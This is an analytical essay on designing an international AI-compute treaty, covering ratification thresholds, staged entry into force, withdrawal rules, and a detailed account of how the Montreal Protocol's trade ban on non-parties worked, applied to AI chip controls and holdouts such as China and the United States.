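**Chips by location** are the most natural measure, since inspectors visit data centres, but the figures go out of date quickly. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the chips that existed when negotiators adopted a text would make up only about 15% of the world's stock two years later. After a delay as long as Kyoto's, they would make up roughly a thousandth. Individual shares can change almost as fast. If a country has 2 of the world's 100 units and attracts a tenth of the 160 added over the following year, its share rises from 2% to 7% (18 of 260).

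Paris negotiators could rely on emissions figures that governments had been reporting for years, but nothing similar exists for AI chips. In the treaty text published with the book, members have 120 days after entry into force to submit a register of their larger chip clusters, which is too late for the register to help determine whether the treaty enters into force. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to rely on outside estimates or collect declarations beforehand. Governments would also have reasons to misreport. A state that wanted a veto could exaggerate its stock, and one that had received smuggled chips might prefer not to declare them.

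Counting **chips by owner** would be harder to manipulate by shipping hardware across a border. American companies' share rose from 63% to 71% in about two years, so this measure also changes, though more slowly than the total. But a country whose data centres are almost all foreign-owned would count for almost nothing, even though its government controls the sites and the electricity. That is acceptable if the companies' home state is a member and applies the cap to what they do abroad. Otherwise the clause would ignore the places where training could move.

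Control of **chokepoints** changes slowest. Building a rival to ASML or TSMC takes many years, so a clause based on chokepoints would probably still make sense if ratification took three or four years. Chokepoints also indicate future compute better than a count of existing chips does. But China has the second-largest stock of compute and controls none of these chokepoints, so a clause that counted only chokepoints would let the treaty enter into force without China. And because so few governments control chokepoints, requiring a weighted share would add little to listing the required countries by name.

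**Recent frontier models** most directly show who can build the most capable systems, which is what the agreement is about. A clause might require ratification by every state where a developer had trained a model using more than a set amount of compute in the previous two years. That threshold would be hard to set. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train, so the European threshold of 10^25 would have missed one of China's best-known models. A lower threshold would include it, but more countries would cross it as training methods improve. Using test scores instead would avoid the need for a compute threshold, but a single release can change the rankings, and states would argue over which tests to use.

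For a treaty that might take several years to ratify, it is safer to require ratification by named states and by states that control chokepoints than by states holding a set share of compute. A compute share is more useful as a supplement, if negotiators fix the figures in an annex when they adopt the text, as the parties to Kyoto and Paris effectively did for emissions. The figures would soon be out of date, but everyone would know what the condition was. Recalculating them every six months would keep them accurate, but a state could then gain or lose a veto while others were still debating ratification.

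### Starting in stages

A named list lets each state on it delay the treaty for everyone. Drafters can reduce this power by letting parts of the treaty start earlier. The Vienna Convention allows states to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, and a state can stop by giving notice that it doesn't intend to join. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade governed much of world trade provisionally for nearly half a century.

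The test ban is a more limited example. Its 187 signatories belong to a commission that has built a worldwide network of stations for detecting nuclear explosions, and the network works even though the treaty is not in force. On-site inspections, which are what a government would most want after a suspicious signal, cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

An AI agreement could begin with chip inventories and advance notice of large training runs. Scher and colleagues sketch such a path as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration and early work on tracking chips. They would then exchange confidential information about their most consequential AI systems each year and tell each other before major training runs. The full agreement would take effect only after they had negotiated the cap and tested ways of checking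 how chips are used. Each early step needs only two governments, and the inventories would supply the figures that a weighted share requires.

Some legal scholars favour a framework convention, which sets out general duties first and leaves the details to later protocols. The usual example is the UN climate convention, under which states later negotiated the Kyoto Protocol. Scholefield and colleagues report that Villalobos and Maas advise listing the likely protocols at the outset, with timelines for negotiating them, so that the convention doesn't remain too broad to matter. But a framework would only postpone the veto problem. The United States had already joined the climate convention and still rejected Kyoto.

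If members begin to restrain their training provisionally, however, a holdout benefits before it has ratified and has less reason to hurry. Members also lose the threat to do nothing without it, which was already weak in the model with ten equal states. Inventories and inspections have less of this drawback, because they burden members little and give the holdout hardly any benefit. This suggests applying them provisionally but having the cap take effect only once the threshold is met.

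A treaty can also let states waive its threshold. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, a 1967 agreement that bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, required every state in the region to ratify and outside powers to accept related protocols before it took effect. But any state could waive these conditions for itself, and the treaty took effect in 1969 among those that did. Brazil ratified in 1968 without a waiver, so it wasn't bound until 1994. The waiver let willing states start without Brazil, but it also left them bound for 25 years while Brazil, one of the countries that mattered most, was not.

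For AI, a waiver might apply only after a deadline. If the United States or China had not ratified within 18 months, the states that had ratified could vote to bring the agreement into force without it. This would limit how long a holdout could bargain, which matters if dangerous capabilities are only a few years away. But the holdout would know in advance that the others may go ahead, so a government that preferred to free ride might wait out the 18 months. Drafters should therefore include the waiver only if they think a partial agreement would gain valuable time, and they should accept that it makes full membership less likely.

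None of these clauses prevents a state from leaving once the treaty is in force. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and the agreement stayed in force throughout. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to start. If the United States left an AI agreement that had started with full participation, coverage would drop from 100% to 28%, and the cap would still bind the remaining members.

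Members could also withdraw, but the notice period would limit how quickly they could leave. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to hand over or disable its larger chip clusters. Finke recommends four months, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken that long and members might need to respond before an outside state overtook them. He also thinks a realistic chance of an outside state overtaking the members could count as a fundamental change of circumstances, one of the few grounds in international law for leaving a treaty that has no exit clause.

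Drafters could instead write a second threshold that suspends the cap automatically if coverage falls below, say, two-thirds of the world's compute. Members would then never be bound by the cap while the United States was free to exceed it. But the United States could suspend everyone's obligations at any time by leaving, and China could do the same if the clause named it.

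## How the Montreal Protocol's trade ban on non-parties worked

The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of a treaty that used trade penalties to bring outsiders in. Governments agreed to it in 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons, which destroy the ozone layer. Members stopped trading these chemicals with states that hadn't joined, and by 2009 every country had joined. The ban probably deserves a good share of the credit, but a fund also paid poorer countries' costs, and China and India would not join without that money.

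CFCs were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronic circuits. The original protocol required rich members to halve their production and consumption of the five main CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998. Members later tightened this to an almost complete phase-out by the end of 1995. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year got ten extra years.

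### What Article 4 banned

The rules on trade with non-members are in Article 4, and they took effect in stages.

| Trade with non-members | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Importing the main CFCs and halons | Ban from January 1990 |
| Exporting them | Ban from January 1993 |
| Importing listed products that contain them | Ban due by May 1993 |
| Importing products made with them but not containing them | Plan dropped in 1993 |

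The export ban in the 1987 text, which UNEP's *Article 4* reproduces, applied only to developing-country members. Amendments later extended it to all members.

The ban on products covered six categories, listed in UNEP's *Annex D* (1991): vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers. The list took effect in May 1992, and members that hadn't objected had a year to stop importing these products from non-parties. Members never made similar lists for the chemicals they added later. By then the main producers had joined, and the chemicals would be gone before a product ban could start.

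The plan to extend the trade ban to goods made with CFCs could have affected a very wide range of trade, from computers to frozen food. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that a CFC solvent used to clean a circuit board leaves nothing for a customs officer to detect. It also reports that the protocol's technical experts concluded that finding any traces in other goods would cost far more than the benefit to the ozone layer. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, members accepted that such a ban was not feasible "at this stage" and asked the experts to keep reviewing it.

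Article 4 also required members to discourage exports of technology for making or using the chemicals, and to stop offering new subsidies, aid or credit for exports that would help non-members produce them. It exempted equipment for recycling the chemicals or developing alternatives.

A non-member could escape the trade bans by behaving like a member. It had to submit data, and a meeting of the members had to find that it fully complied with the limits and with Article 4, which meant it also had to refuse trade with other non-members. At first this exemption covered only imports from such a state, but the current text in UNEP's *Article 4* also covers exports to it. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) explains that a small standing committee of members examined the data and judged which non-members qualified. The exemption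 therefore allowed a government that disliked the treaty for political reasons to keep its trade without also exempting free riders.

The bans also helped members tighten the protocol over time. A state that joined but did not ratify a later amendment counted as a non-member for the chemicals that amendment added. This mattered because many members were slow to ratify the amendments. In September 1997 the protocol had 163 members, but only 116 had ratified the 1990 amendment and 72 the 1992 one.

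### Why the protocol limited both production and consumption

Negotiators argued about whether to limit the production of CFCs or their consumption, and decided to limit both. The protocol defines consumption as:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Suppose a member makes and uses 100 tonnes a year and has to cut by half.

| What the treaty limits | Member makes | Member uses | How trade can undo the cut |
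|---|---|---|---|
| Production only | 50 | 100 | Imports 50 from a non-member |
| Consumption only | 100 | 50 | Exports 50 to a non-member |
| Both | 50 | 50 | Neither route is open |

If an agreement limited only production, a factory outside it could replace everything a member stopped making, which would be a leakage rate of 100%. A member's own factory could keep running at full output and sell the surplus abroad if the agreement limited only consumption.

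From January 1993, Article 3 also stopped members from subtracting exports to non-members when they calculated their consumption. Before then, a member could make 50 tonnes, sell 10 to a non-member and import 10 from another member, and its consumption would still be 50. Under the new rule it would be 60, which is over the limit in this example. Exporters therefore had a reason to press their customers in non-member countries to support joining, even before the export ban covered every member.

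The two limits could not stop a non-member from making CFCs for its own people. They also did not cover the CFCs inside imported products such as refrigerators, because the formula counts only chemicals shipped in bulk. The product ban covered those imports.

Kyoto, by contrast, limited only emissions on a country's own territory. Barrett argues that Montreal's limit on consumption made countries more willing to take part because it reduced leakage.

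### Why the threat was believable

Barrett warns that threats of strong trade restrictions may not be credible, but he thinks Montreal's were, because the restrictions protected members from leakage. A member that had closed its own CFC plants did not want a competitor abroad to take over those plants' customers, and refusing the competitor's goods protected the member's industry as well as the ozone layer.

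The ban's negotiators disagreed about its purpose. Duncan Brack, who wrote a detailed study of the protocol's trade rules, found that some remembered wider membership as the main aim. Others thought the rules were mainly meant to stop industry from moving to non-members, and that wider membership was a side effect. The protocol's text supports both accounts. The exemption for states that complied without joining makes most sense if the worry was industry moving, while the rule about subtracting exports was meant to get exporters to persuade their customers to join. The disagreement may even have made the ban more credible, because a government that cared only about protecting its own factories still had a reason to enforce it.

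Barrett also says that members never had to impose the restrictions, because the threat was enough to change behaviour. This is broadly right about large economies but too strong as a description of the law. From January 1990, members had to refuse CFCs from all non-parties without an exemption, and there were many of these. However, no major trading country was excluded for long.

Members could not have enforced one part of the threat, a possible ban on goods made with CFCs. South Korea exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and such a ban put its sales to the United States and Europe at risk. It joined in 1992. A year later, members accepted that they couldn't tell which electronics had been made with CFCs. The threat worked because nobody knew this in time, and a similar threat might be less effective against a future holdout that knows this history.

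The bans could also have conflicted with trade law, which generally forbids import bans and requires members of the World Trade Organization to treat one another's goods equally. Trade law has exceptions for environmental measures, but nobody has tested whether Article 4 would qualify. By 1997 only 24 countries, with about 120 million people between them, were outside the protocol, and none brought a case.

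### How much of the membership the ban explains

According to the OECD, very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the 1990 members' meeting in London. The trade rules and the ten-year grace period had both been in the text since 1987, so together they were clearly not enough to persuade most developing countries to join. At the London meeting, members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, and membership then grew quickly. It became universal in September 2009, when East Timor ratified (de Anzizu, 2023, *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*).

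South Korea is the best evidence that the ban worked. Its factories supplied 36% of the CFCs it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient and ignored the ban on chemicals. Early estimates of the cost of switching away from CFCs were much higher than anything it could expect from the Fund. The obvious reason to join was to protect its exports. But the OECD lists several other reasons, including public concern about the ozone layer, technical help and the grace period, and we can't tell from one country's decision how much each of them mattered.

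China and India are the strongest evidence that the Fund mattered. Together they had nearly 40% of the world's population, and their use of CFCs was expected to climb as more people could afford refrigerators. Both said they would join only if they received adequate financial help. The Fund's first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was $160 million, and rich members added $80 million to cover these two countries. The threat of losing trade was probably weaker for them than for South Korea, since they could expect to sell most of their refrigerators at home.

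The Protocol's Multilateral Fund pays developing countries' extra costs of complying, and rich members contribute in proportion to their United Nations dues. Developing and rich countries have seven seats each on its executive committee, and if the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of each group. By 1997 the World Bank was managing $250 million of projects to eliminate just over 50,000 tonnes of annual use of ozone-depleting substances, or about $5,000 a tonne. For projects run by the UN Development Programme, the figure was nearly $8,000. Developing countries were still using around 200,000 tonnes, which would have cost between $1 billion and $1.6 billion to eliminate at those rates. Rich members had paid in $2.27 billion by July 2007.

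The OECD's explanation combines the Fund and the trade ban. The Fund brought in China and India, which left a market outside the agreement so small that almost every other country did better by joining. This fits the tipping-point model, because the Fund raised membership past the point where the trade ban could draw in further members by itself.

A small country without a CFC factory would lose its foreign supply from 1993 if it stayed out, which could leave it unable to repair its refrigerators. Joining required almost nothing of it at first, because it could go on importing CFCs for years. Rich members could produce up to 15% above their limits to supply developing countries and to keep their own plants economical as output shrank.

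The arrangement also let a country join long before it cut anything. The OECD's figures for CFCs and halons, in tonnes weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone, changed very differently from one member to another.

| | 1986 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 364,000 | about zero |
| European Community/Union | 343,000 | 39,700 |
| Japan | 135,000 | 19,700 |
| China | 46,600 | 90,900 |
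| South Korea | 11,500 | 13,100 |
| India | 2,390 | 7,000 |

Statistical evidence on why states joined is thin. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, say there are few rigorous economic studies of the protocol. They found that countries with more regional trade agreements ratified its amendments sooner, especially if those agreements mentioned the protocol or ozone-depleting chemicals. Trade agreements without such clauses also had an effect, which suggests that governments didn't want to risk their gains from trade. This supports the idea that trade mattered, but the study covers amendments, which most countries ratified after joining the protocol, and the pressure came partly from other treaties. Brack concludes that the trade rules contributed significantly to attracting members.

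The ban's effect on relocation is similarly uncertain. The OECD found very few documented cases of companies moving CFC production to escape the limits, and credits the various efforts to widen membership, including the ban. But because nearly every country had joined, companies had few places left to move to.

### Cheap substitutes, willing producers and self-interest

The protocol would have had some of its success without the trade ban. Substitutes were cheaper and arrived faster than almost anyone had expected. In 1989 the chemical company DuPont estimated that methods using no fluorocarbons would replace 32% of CFC use by 2000. Four years later it raised that estimate to 49%. Texas Instruments redesigned the way it made circuit boards and saved over $300,000 a year in cleaning costs. Production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade, according to Dugoua (2021).

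But the low cost was not obvious when governments signed. In 1987, American companies owned more than $128 billion worth of equipment that depended on CFCs, and industry insisted that no affordable alternative existed. DuPont had said in October 1986 that it could sell substitutes in volume within five years, given the right incentives. The protocol provided such an incentive by closing the worldwide market for CFCs, so the cheap substitutes were partly its result. The trade ban presumably strengthened that incentive, because investors could expect no large market to remain for the old chemicals.

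Barrett points out that the companies making CFCs were also the ones best placed to make the replacements. The protocol closed one market for them but opened another, which helps explain why the large producers accepted the limits. Other countries had a reason to switch apart from the penalties, since a country that stayed with CFCs risked being stuck with obsolete equipment. In 1997, African governments complained that imports of used refrigerators were leaving them with such equipment.

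Self-interest explains much of what the rich countries did. The benefits were large, mainly because less ultraviolet radiation means fewer deaths from skin cancer. Dutch and American researchers cited by the OECD estimated that skin cancer rates would quadruple by 2100 without limits, but would peak at about 10% above normal under the protocol as amended in 1992. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had restricted CFCs in spray cans before the treaty.

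The evidence suggests that rich countries would have cut their CFC use substantially even without the trade ban in Article 4, and that the ban and the Multilateral Fund mainly influenced other countries. Self-interest is a poor explanation for why later members joined, because a country that used hardly any CFCs could easily have benefited from other countries' cuts without joining.

### Cheating after everyone had joined

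Once all countries had joined the protocol, the ban on trade with non-members no longer applied to any country. The remaining problems were smuggling and members that broke the rules.

By 1997, smugglers were moving an estimated 20,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals a year. Owners of old air conditioners and refrigerators in rich countries still wanted CFCs to service them, and developing countries could still make them legally. Recycled CFCs were exempt from the limits, so smugglers could label new CFCs as recycled. The protocol's members responded by agreeing to license all imports and exports. They rejected a proposal to ban trade in the chemicals with any member that failed to set up a licensing system.

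Members had already shown that they preferred helping rule-breakers to punishing them. In 1995 Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine reported that they were about to miss their limits. An international environmental fund offered to pay for the necessary projects in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine if the protocol's compliance committee approved each country's plan. Victor explains that some members had been reluctant to accept a tougher procedure because they weren't sure they could comply themselves. Threatening to withhold money could work quickly, at least on a small country. When the committee threatened to cut off Mauritania's support from the Multilateral Fund, it got results almost immediately.

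The most serious known breach came later and involved CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. China, like other developing countries, had to stop producing it by 2010. After 2012, atmospheric scientists found that emissions were rising again. In 2019 Rigby and co-authors, cited by Lundberg and colleagues, traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell soon after the discovery became public and the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers.

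The CFC-11 episode was cheating rather than leakage, and Article 4 did nothing to prevent it. Fortunately, CFC-11 escapes into the air, where monitoring stations in other countries can detect it without anyone's permission.

### The conditions that made the ban work

- Members controlled most of the market early on, since the protocol could not start without two-thirds of world consumption.
- Imposing the ban helped members' own industries, so outsiders had little reason to think it was a bluff.
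- Outsiders needed something from members, either the chemicals themselves or customers for their exports.
- Customs officers could recognise a drum of CFCs or a refrigerator, and members gave up on the goods they couldn't check.
- Compliance was affordable, because substitutes became cheap, poorer countries had ten extra years and the Fund paid their extra costs.
- A state could avoid the penalty by keeping to the same limits as members, even if it never joined.

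## Whether trade penalties and access to compute could bring AI holdouts in

The threat of losing trade helped bring countries into the Montreal Protocol because they needed something from its members and could comply cheaply. Most small states would be in a similar position if the United States and China both belonged to an AI agreement, but a middle-sized state with a large stock of chips could hold out for years. Trade penalties alone would probably not bring in China, and other countries have very little they could withhold from the United States.

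### What members could threaten or offer

| Instrument | What a non-member loses | What it costs members |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips and chip-making machines | New computing capacity | Sales by their chip companies |
| Banning imports of AI services | Customers in member countries | Higher prices or weaker models for their own users |
| A tariff on all goods | Some export income | Dearer imports, and perhaps retaliation |
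| Computing time, technical help and money for members | A share of these benefits | The money and chips to provide them |

MIRI's package for non-members includes everything in the table except a general tariff, though it leaves room for broader trade restrictions. Scher and colleagues would let only members own AI chips that, unsupervised, could lead to superintelligence. MIRI would also ban imports of AI services developed in non-member countries, limit the raw materials and other inputs that their AI industries need, and impose economic sanctions and visa bans on states that still refuse. The draft also allows members to disrupt dangerous AI projects by coercive means as a last resort.

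In return, members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share their costs. MIRI expects small countries to hesitate mainly because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, only Executive Council members, at first the United States and China, would fund the coalition's regular budget.

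The treaty text published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a much harsher penalty. Members would need the treaty agency's permission to sell non-members any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, even if it had nothing to do with AI. Manufacturers introduced that technology around 2011, so the rule would cover the main processor in nearly every new phone and laptop. Few countries could do without these, but the electronics companies that sell them would also suffer, and the agency might come under heavy pressure to approve the sales.

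Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a club that would need the United States but could start with its allies instead of China. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and use their control of the chip supply chain to stop non-members from undermining those two commitments. The plan would restrict members less than MIRI's draft would, because they could keep training larger models as long as they regulated them.

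Two other designs make access to chips the main reason to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to a state unless it complied with an international AI agency's safeguards. In Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the United States, China and every other country that hosts advanced chip manufacturing would negotiate the agreement. They would then deny high-end hardware to states that didn't sign and offer technical support to those that did. Including the chip-making states from the start avoids having to threaten them later.

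Shared compute could be a fairly cheap inducement. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Setting aside 1% of them, or 220,000 chips, for smaller members would have cost about $7 billion at 2025 prices, three times what rich countries had paid into the Montreal Protocol's fund by July 2007. Keeping the chips in the founding members' data centres and giving other members remote access would be safer than shipping them abroad, because a state that left the agreement would lose its computing time at once and no one would have to recover the chips.

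### Nordhaus's climate club

A tariff on all goods could put pressure on a country that has no interest in AI chips. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus modelled a group of countries that adopt a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff is meant to make countries join, so unlike a border carbon adjustment, it doesn't depend on how much carbon was emitted in making a product.

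Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested tariffs of up to 10%. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little. At a carbon price of $12.50 a tonne, a 1% tariff was enough for every region to join, but at $50 it took about 5%. At $100, none of the tariffs he tested achieved much. Small penalties can therefore produce a large coalition if members don't have to do too much. Nordhaus also wanted to change trade law to allow these tariffs and prohibit retaliation against them.

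Whether a trade penalty would bring a state into an AI agreement depends on how much the state thinks it would gain from unrestricted development. Suppose a state exports $50 billion worth of goods a year to members, who impose a 5% tariff. It would lose at most roughly $2.5 billion a year, because its exporters could always cut their prices enough to cancel out the tariff. Avoiding that loss would be a good reason to join for a state with no leading AI developer, since it would give up almost nothing under a training cap.

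The same tariff would hardly influence the United States, which exported about $2 trillion worth of goods in 2024. If all its customers joined the club, a 5% tariff would cost it up to $100 billion a year, or about 0.3% of its economy. A government that expected advanced AI to make the economy even 1% larger would accept the tariff rather than join.

### How well Montreal's conditions fit AI

AI chips are good candidates for a trade ban because they are physical goods and a few countries control their production. But they keep working after the supply stops, whereas a country that lost its supply of CFCs would eventually be unable to refill its refrigerators. Suppose a non-member country has 100,000 H100-class chips, a tenth of them fail each year, and it can't replace any. After five years it would still have 59,000. Running at 40% of their top speed, these could complete a training run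 of 10^26 FLOP in 49 days, compared with 29 days for the original stock. A chip ban would make the country's AI industry less competitive long before it made a dangerous training run impossible.

Members could withhold much less of the knowledge behind AI than of the compute. Copying a model's parameters costs almost nothing, and they can be sent abroad without a physical shipment for customs to inspect. Members could deny non-members access to models whose parameters their companies keep secret, but a user abroad might get access through a company in a member country.

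A ban on AI services from non-members, like a ban on electronics made with CFCs, would be hard to enforce because some violations would be hard to detect. Members could block a foreign chatbot, but they would struggle to find a non-member's open-weight model inside software that a local company sells.

Members would probably be willing to ban foreign AI services because the ban, like Montreal's import bans, would protect their own companies from rivals that didn't have to follow the cap. Refusing to sell chips, by contrast, takes customers away from some of the members' most valuable companies. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Netherlands joined an American-led group on AI supply chains while lobbying against a bill that would let Washington block some of ASML's sales to China.

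While chips are scarce, a chip maker loses little revenue by refusing one customer, because another will buy the chips. If a training cap reduced demand in member countries, chip makers would have more chips left to sell and more reason to lobby for exports to non-members. The threat to withhold chips may therefore be easier to make before an agreement starts than to maintain afterwards.

More capable models also lack the cheap substitutes that CFCs had. Members could keep using existing AI, and the MIRI draft exempts some specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars. This would satisfy a government that only wants useful software. But a government that hopes AI will give it a lasting economic or military lead would have to give up that hope, and a fund could not easily compensate it for that loss.

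### Small and middle-sized holdouts

If the United States, China and the main chip-making states all joined, a small state outside the agreement could buy large numbers of advanced chips only from members, and the members would probably include most of its export customers. It would give up little by joining, because it couldn't afford to train a leading model anyway. Most such states would probably join, as Scher and colleagues expect. A government that already endures heavy sanctions, such as North Korea's, might still refuse.

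The pressure on holdouts would be weaker if China stayed out, since a small country could rent computing capacity from Chinese companies or download their models. China couldn't replace the whole supply of computing capacity, but a small country that only wanted to run existing models wouldn't need much.

A chip ban would hurt a middle-sized state less in the first few years if it already had many chips. If it also had a promising AI company, accepting a training cap would be a significant sacrifice. Broader trade penalties would therefore matter more to it than a chip ban. MIRI argues that most countries with large stocks of advanced chips depend heavily on trade and technology from the United States, China or both. If both countries threatened to restrict that trade, few governments would want to risk losing it. If only one did, a holdout could trade more with the other.

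Other countries could hardly threaten to cut South Korea or the Netherlands out of the chip trade, because their own chip makers need South Korean memory and machines from the Dutch company ASML. Both countries would have to join because they wanted to, because the leaders offered them something such as security guarantees, or because the leaders threatened their trade outside the chip industry.

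### China

A penalty gives a country a reason to join an agreement only if joining would end the penalty. The United States already restricts China's chip purchases, largely to limit China's military and technological power, so it might keep those restrictions whether or not China joined an AI agreement. The strongest chip-related incentive for China would therefore be an offer to lift them.

The treaty text published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would make it easier for members to buy AI chips than the machines that make them. The treaty's agency would normally approve chip sales between members, but for chip-making machines it would first assess the risk that the buyer might divert them or leave the treaty. As a member, China could buy foreign chips under supervision but might still struggle to get the machines for making its own. Beijing might see this as permanent dependence.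 American officials would worry that China would buy several million chips, then leave the treaty and keep them.

China can also retaliate. It processes most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors and many other products. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%. China raised its own to 125% and began requiring licences to export several rare earths. In May the United States agreed to cut its new tariffs to 30%, and China agreed to cut its own to 10%. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to resume that July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on rare-earth magnets. Nvidia had also lobbied for the change, so China's pressure may not have been the only cause.

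Members could stockpile rare earths and build mines and refineries outside China, but new mines and refineries take years. Until then, China could answer a chip ban by withholding rare earths that members' car makers and arms manufacturers need. A coalition without China would have to be willing to accept those losses before it threatened a ban.

### The United States

Denying chips would put little pressure on the United States, which already has most of the world's supply, and the states that would have to cut off its supply rely on it for defence. Members could also ban American AI services, and their own developers would welcome the protection. But their other companies and citizens would lose access to many of the best models, while American developers would keep a huge home market. A general tariff would be a weak incentive for the reasons already given, and President Trump has also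 repeatedly answered foreign tariffs with larger ones.

China's restraint is probably the most valuable thing other countries could offer the United States, since Americans who argue against slowing down mainly fear a Chinese lead. Chinese leaders presumably have a similar fear about the United States. Each country may join to restrain the other, but trade penalties and shared compute look much better suited to bringing in other countries once both have joined than to bringing in either of these two.

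### Whether members would carry out their threats

Barrett warns that severe penalties may not be believable. The five-week tariff war of 2025 fits this warning, since both sides retreated from rates that neither could comfortably keep up. But a mild penalty may be too small to change a holdout's mind.

A smaller and better-targeted threat can work. After the United States imposed steel tariffs in 2002, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled against them, which allowed the European Union (EU) to retaliate. The EU threatened tariffs on politically sensitive products such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the EU's took effect. This suggests starting with penalties that would cost members little, such as a ban on a holdout's AI services, and aiming others at industries that influence the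 holdout's government.

Barrett also points out a weakness in the comparison. The steel tariffs hurt European producers directly, so the EU had its own reason to respond. A safer climate or safer AI benefits every country, so each member would like the others to bear the cost of punishing a holdout. If ten countries can supply the same component, each would prefer that the other nine refuse to sell it. The MIRI draft addresses this by requiring every member to refuse, which would work for chips as long as the few countries that produce them comply.

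Penalties also have to apply to members that break the rules. Otherwise, as Barrett notes, a country could escape them by joining and then ignoring its obligations. He adds that governments may water down a treaty if they expect to face penalties under it. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council needs consensus for any new decision, so it couldn't penalise the United States or China without that country's consent, though other members could still act on their own.

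### Trade law and legitimacy

A general tariff like the one Nordhaus proposed would clearly conflict with the WTO's equal-treatment rules, and so would a ban on selling chips to some countries but not others. Members would probably rely on the security exception, which lets a government do what it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations".

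It is uncertain whether the danger from AI counts as such an emergency. In 2019 a WTO panel decided that it could review a government's use of the exception, though it accepted Russia's restrictions on goods crossing Russian territory from Ukraine. In 2022 other panels rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium qualified. The United States appealed, but the appeals body had lacked enough judges to hear cases since 2019, so the rulings never became binding. A member that lost a case over AI could probably also appeal to keep the ruling from becoming binding, and its main risk would be retaliation.

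A broad coalition could avoid much of this by getting a WTO waiver. In 2003 the WTO granted one for the Kimberley Process, a scheme to stop trade in diamonds that finance wars. Its participants refuse to trade rough diamonds with outsiders. A waiver formally needs the support of three-quarters of the WTO's members, but governments usually decide by consensus. The United States and China might be able to get one for AI if they worked together, but either would probably try to block a waiver that the other could use against it.

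Even if the law allowed some countries to impose an AI agreement on others that never accepted it, their right to do so could still be disputed. Barrett recalls that when Britain brought climate change to the UN Security Council, many governments without a seat were angry that so few countries would discuss it on behalf of everyone. UN Secretary-General António Guterres similarly said in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The MIRI draft could face the same objection, since its council would begin with two members.

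In its favour, the draft would apply the same cap to the United States and China as to everyone else, whereas the nuclear non-proliferation treaty let five countries keep their weapons. But a freeze would preserve those two countries' lead, because they would keep the best existing models and most of the chips. Members could make the arrangement fairer by giving other countries elected seats and a real share of the compute. They could also copy the Montreal Protocol's exemption by lifting the penalties for a non-member that accepted the same limits and inspections.

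### How denial encourages home-grown chips

American export controls have already helped Chinese chip makers win customers from Nvidia. If an AI agreement led other holdouts to invest in chip making, the threat to withhold chips would gradually weaken, and members couldn't restore it by making a better offer later.

This objection is much stronger for China than for other countries. A small state couldn't rebuild the whole supply chain, and even a wealthy middle-sized one would need many years. A government would also have less reason to spend tens of billions of dollars on factories if it could end the ban by joining the treaty than if it expected to remain cut off whatever it did. This is another reason to write the conditions for lifting the ban into the treaty and to make the offer before a holdout has built its own industry.

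### The November 2026 pact and Beijing's reaction

Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group that the Netherlands joined, was launched by the State Department in December 2025 to compete with China on the supply chains behind AI, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan in the group. Pax Silica doesn't limit AI training. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, told the Hudson Institute that the aim was to win the AI race, and accused rivals of using dependence on their supplies "as a leash".

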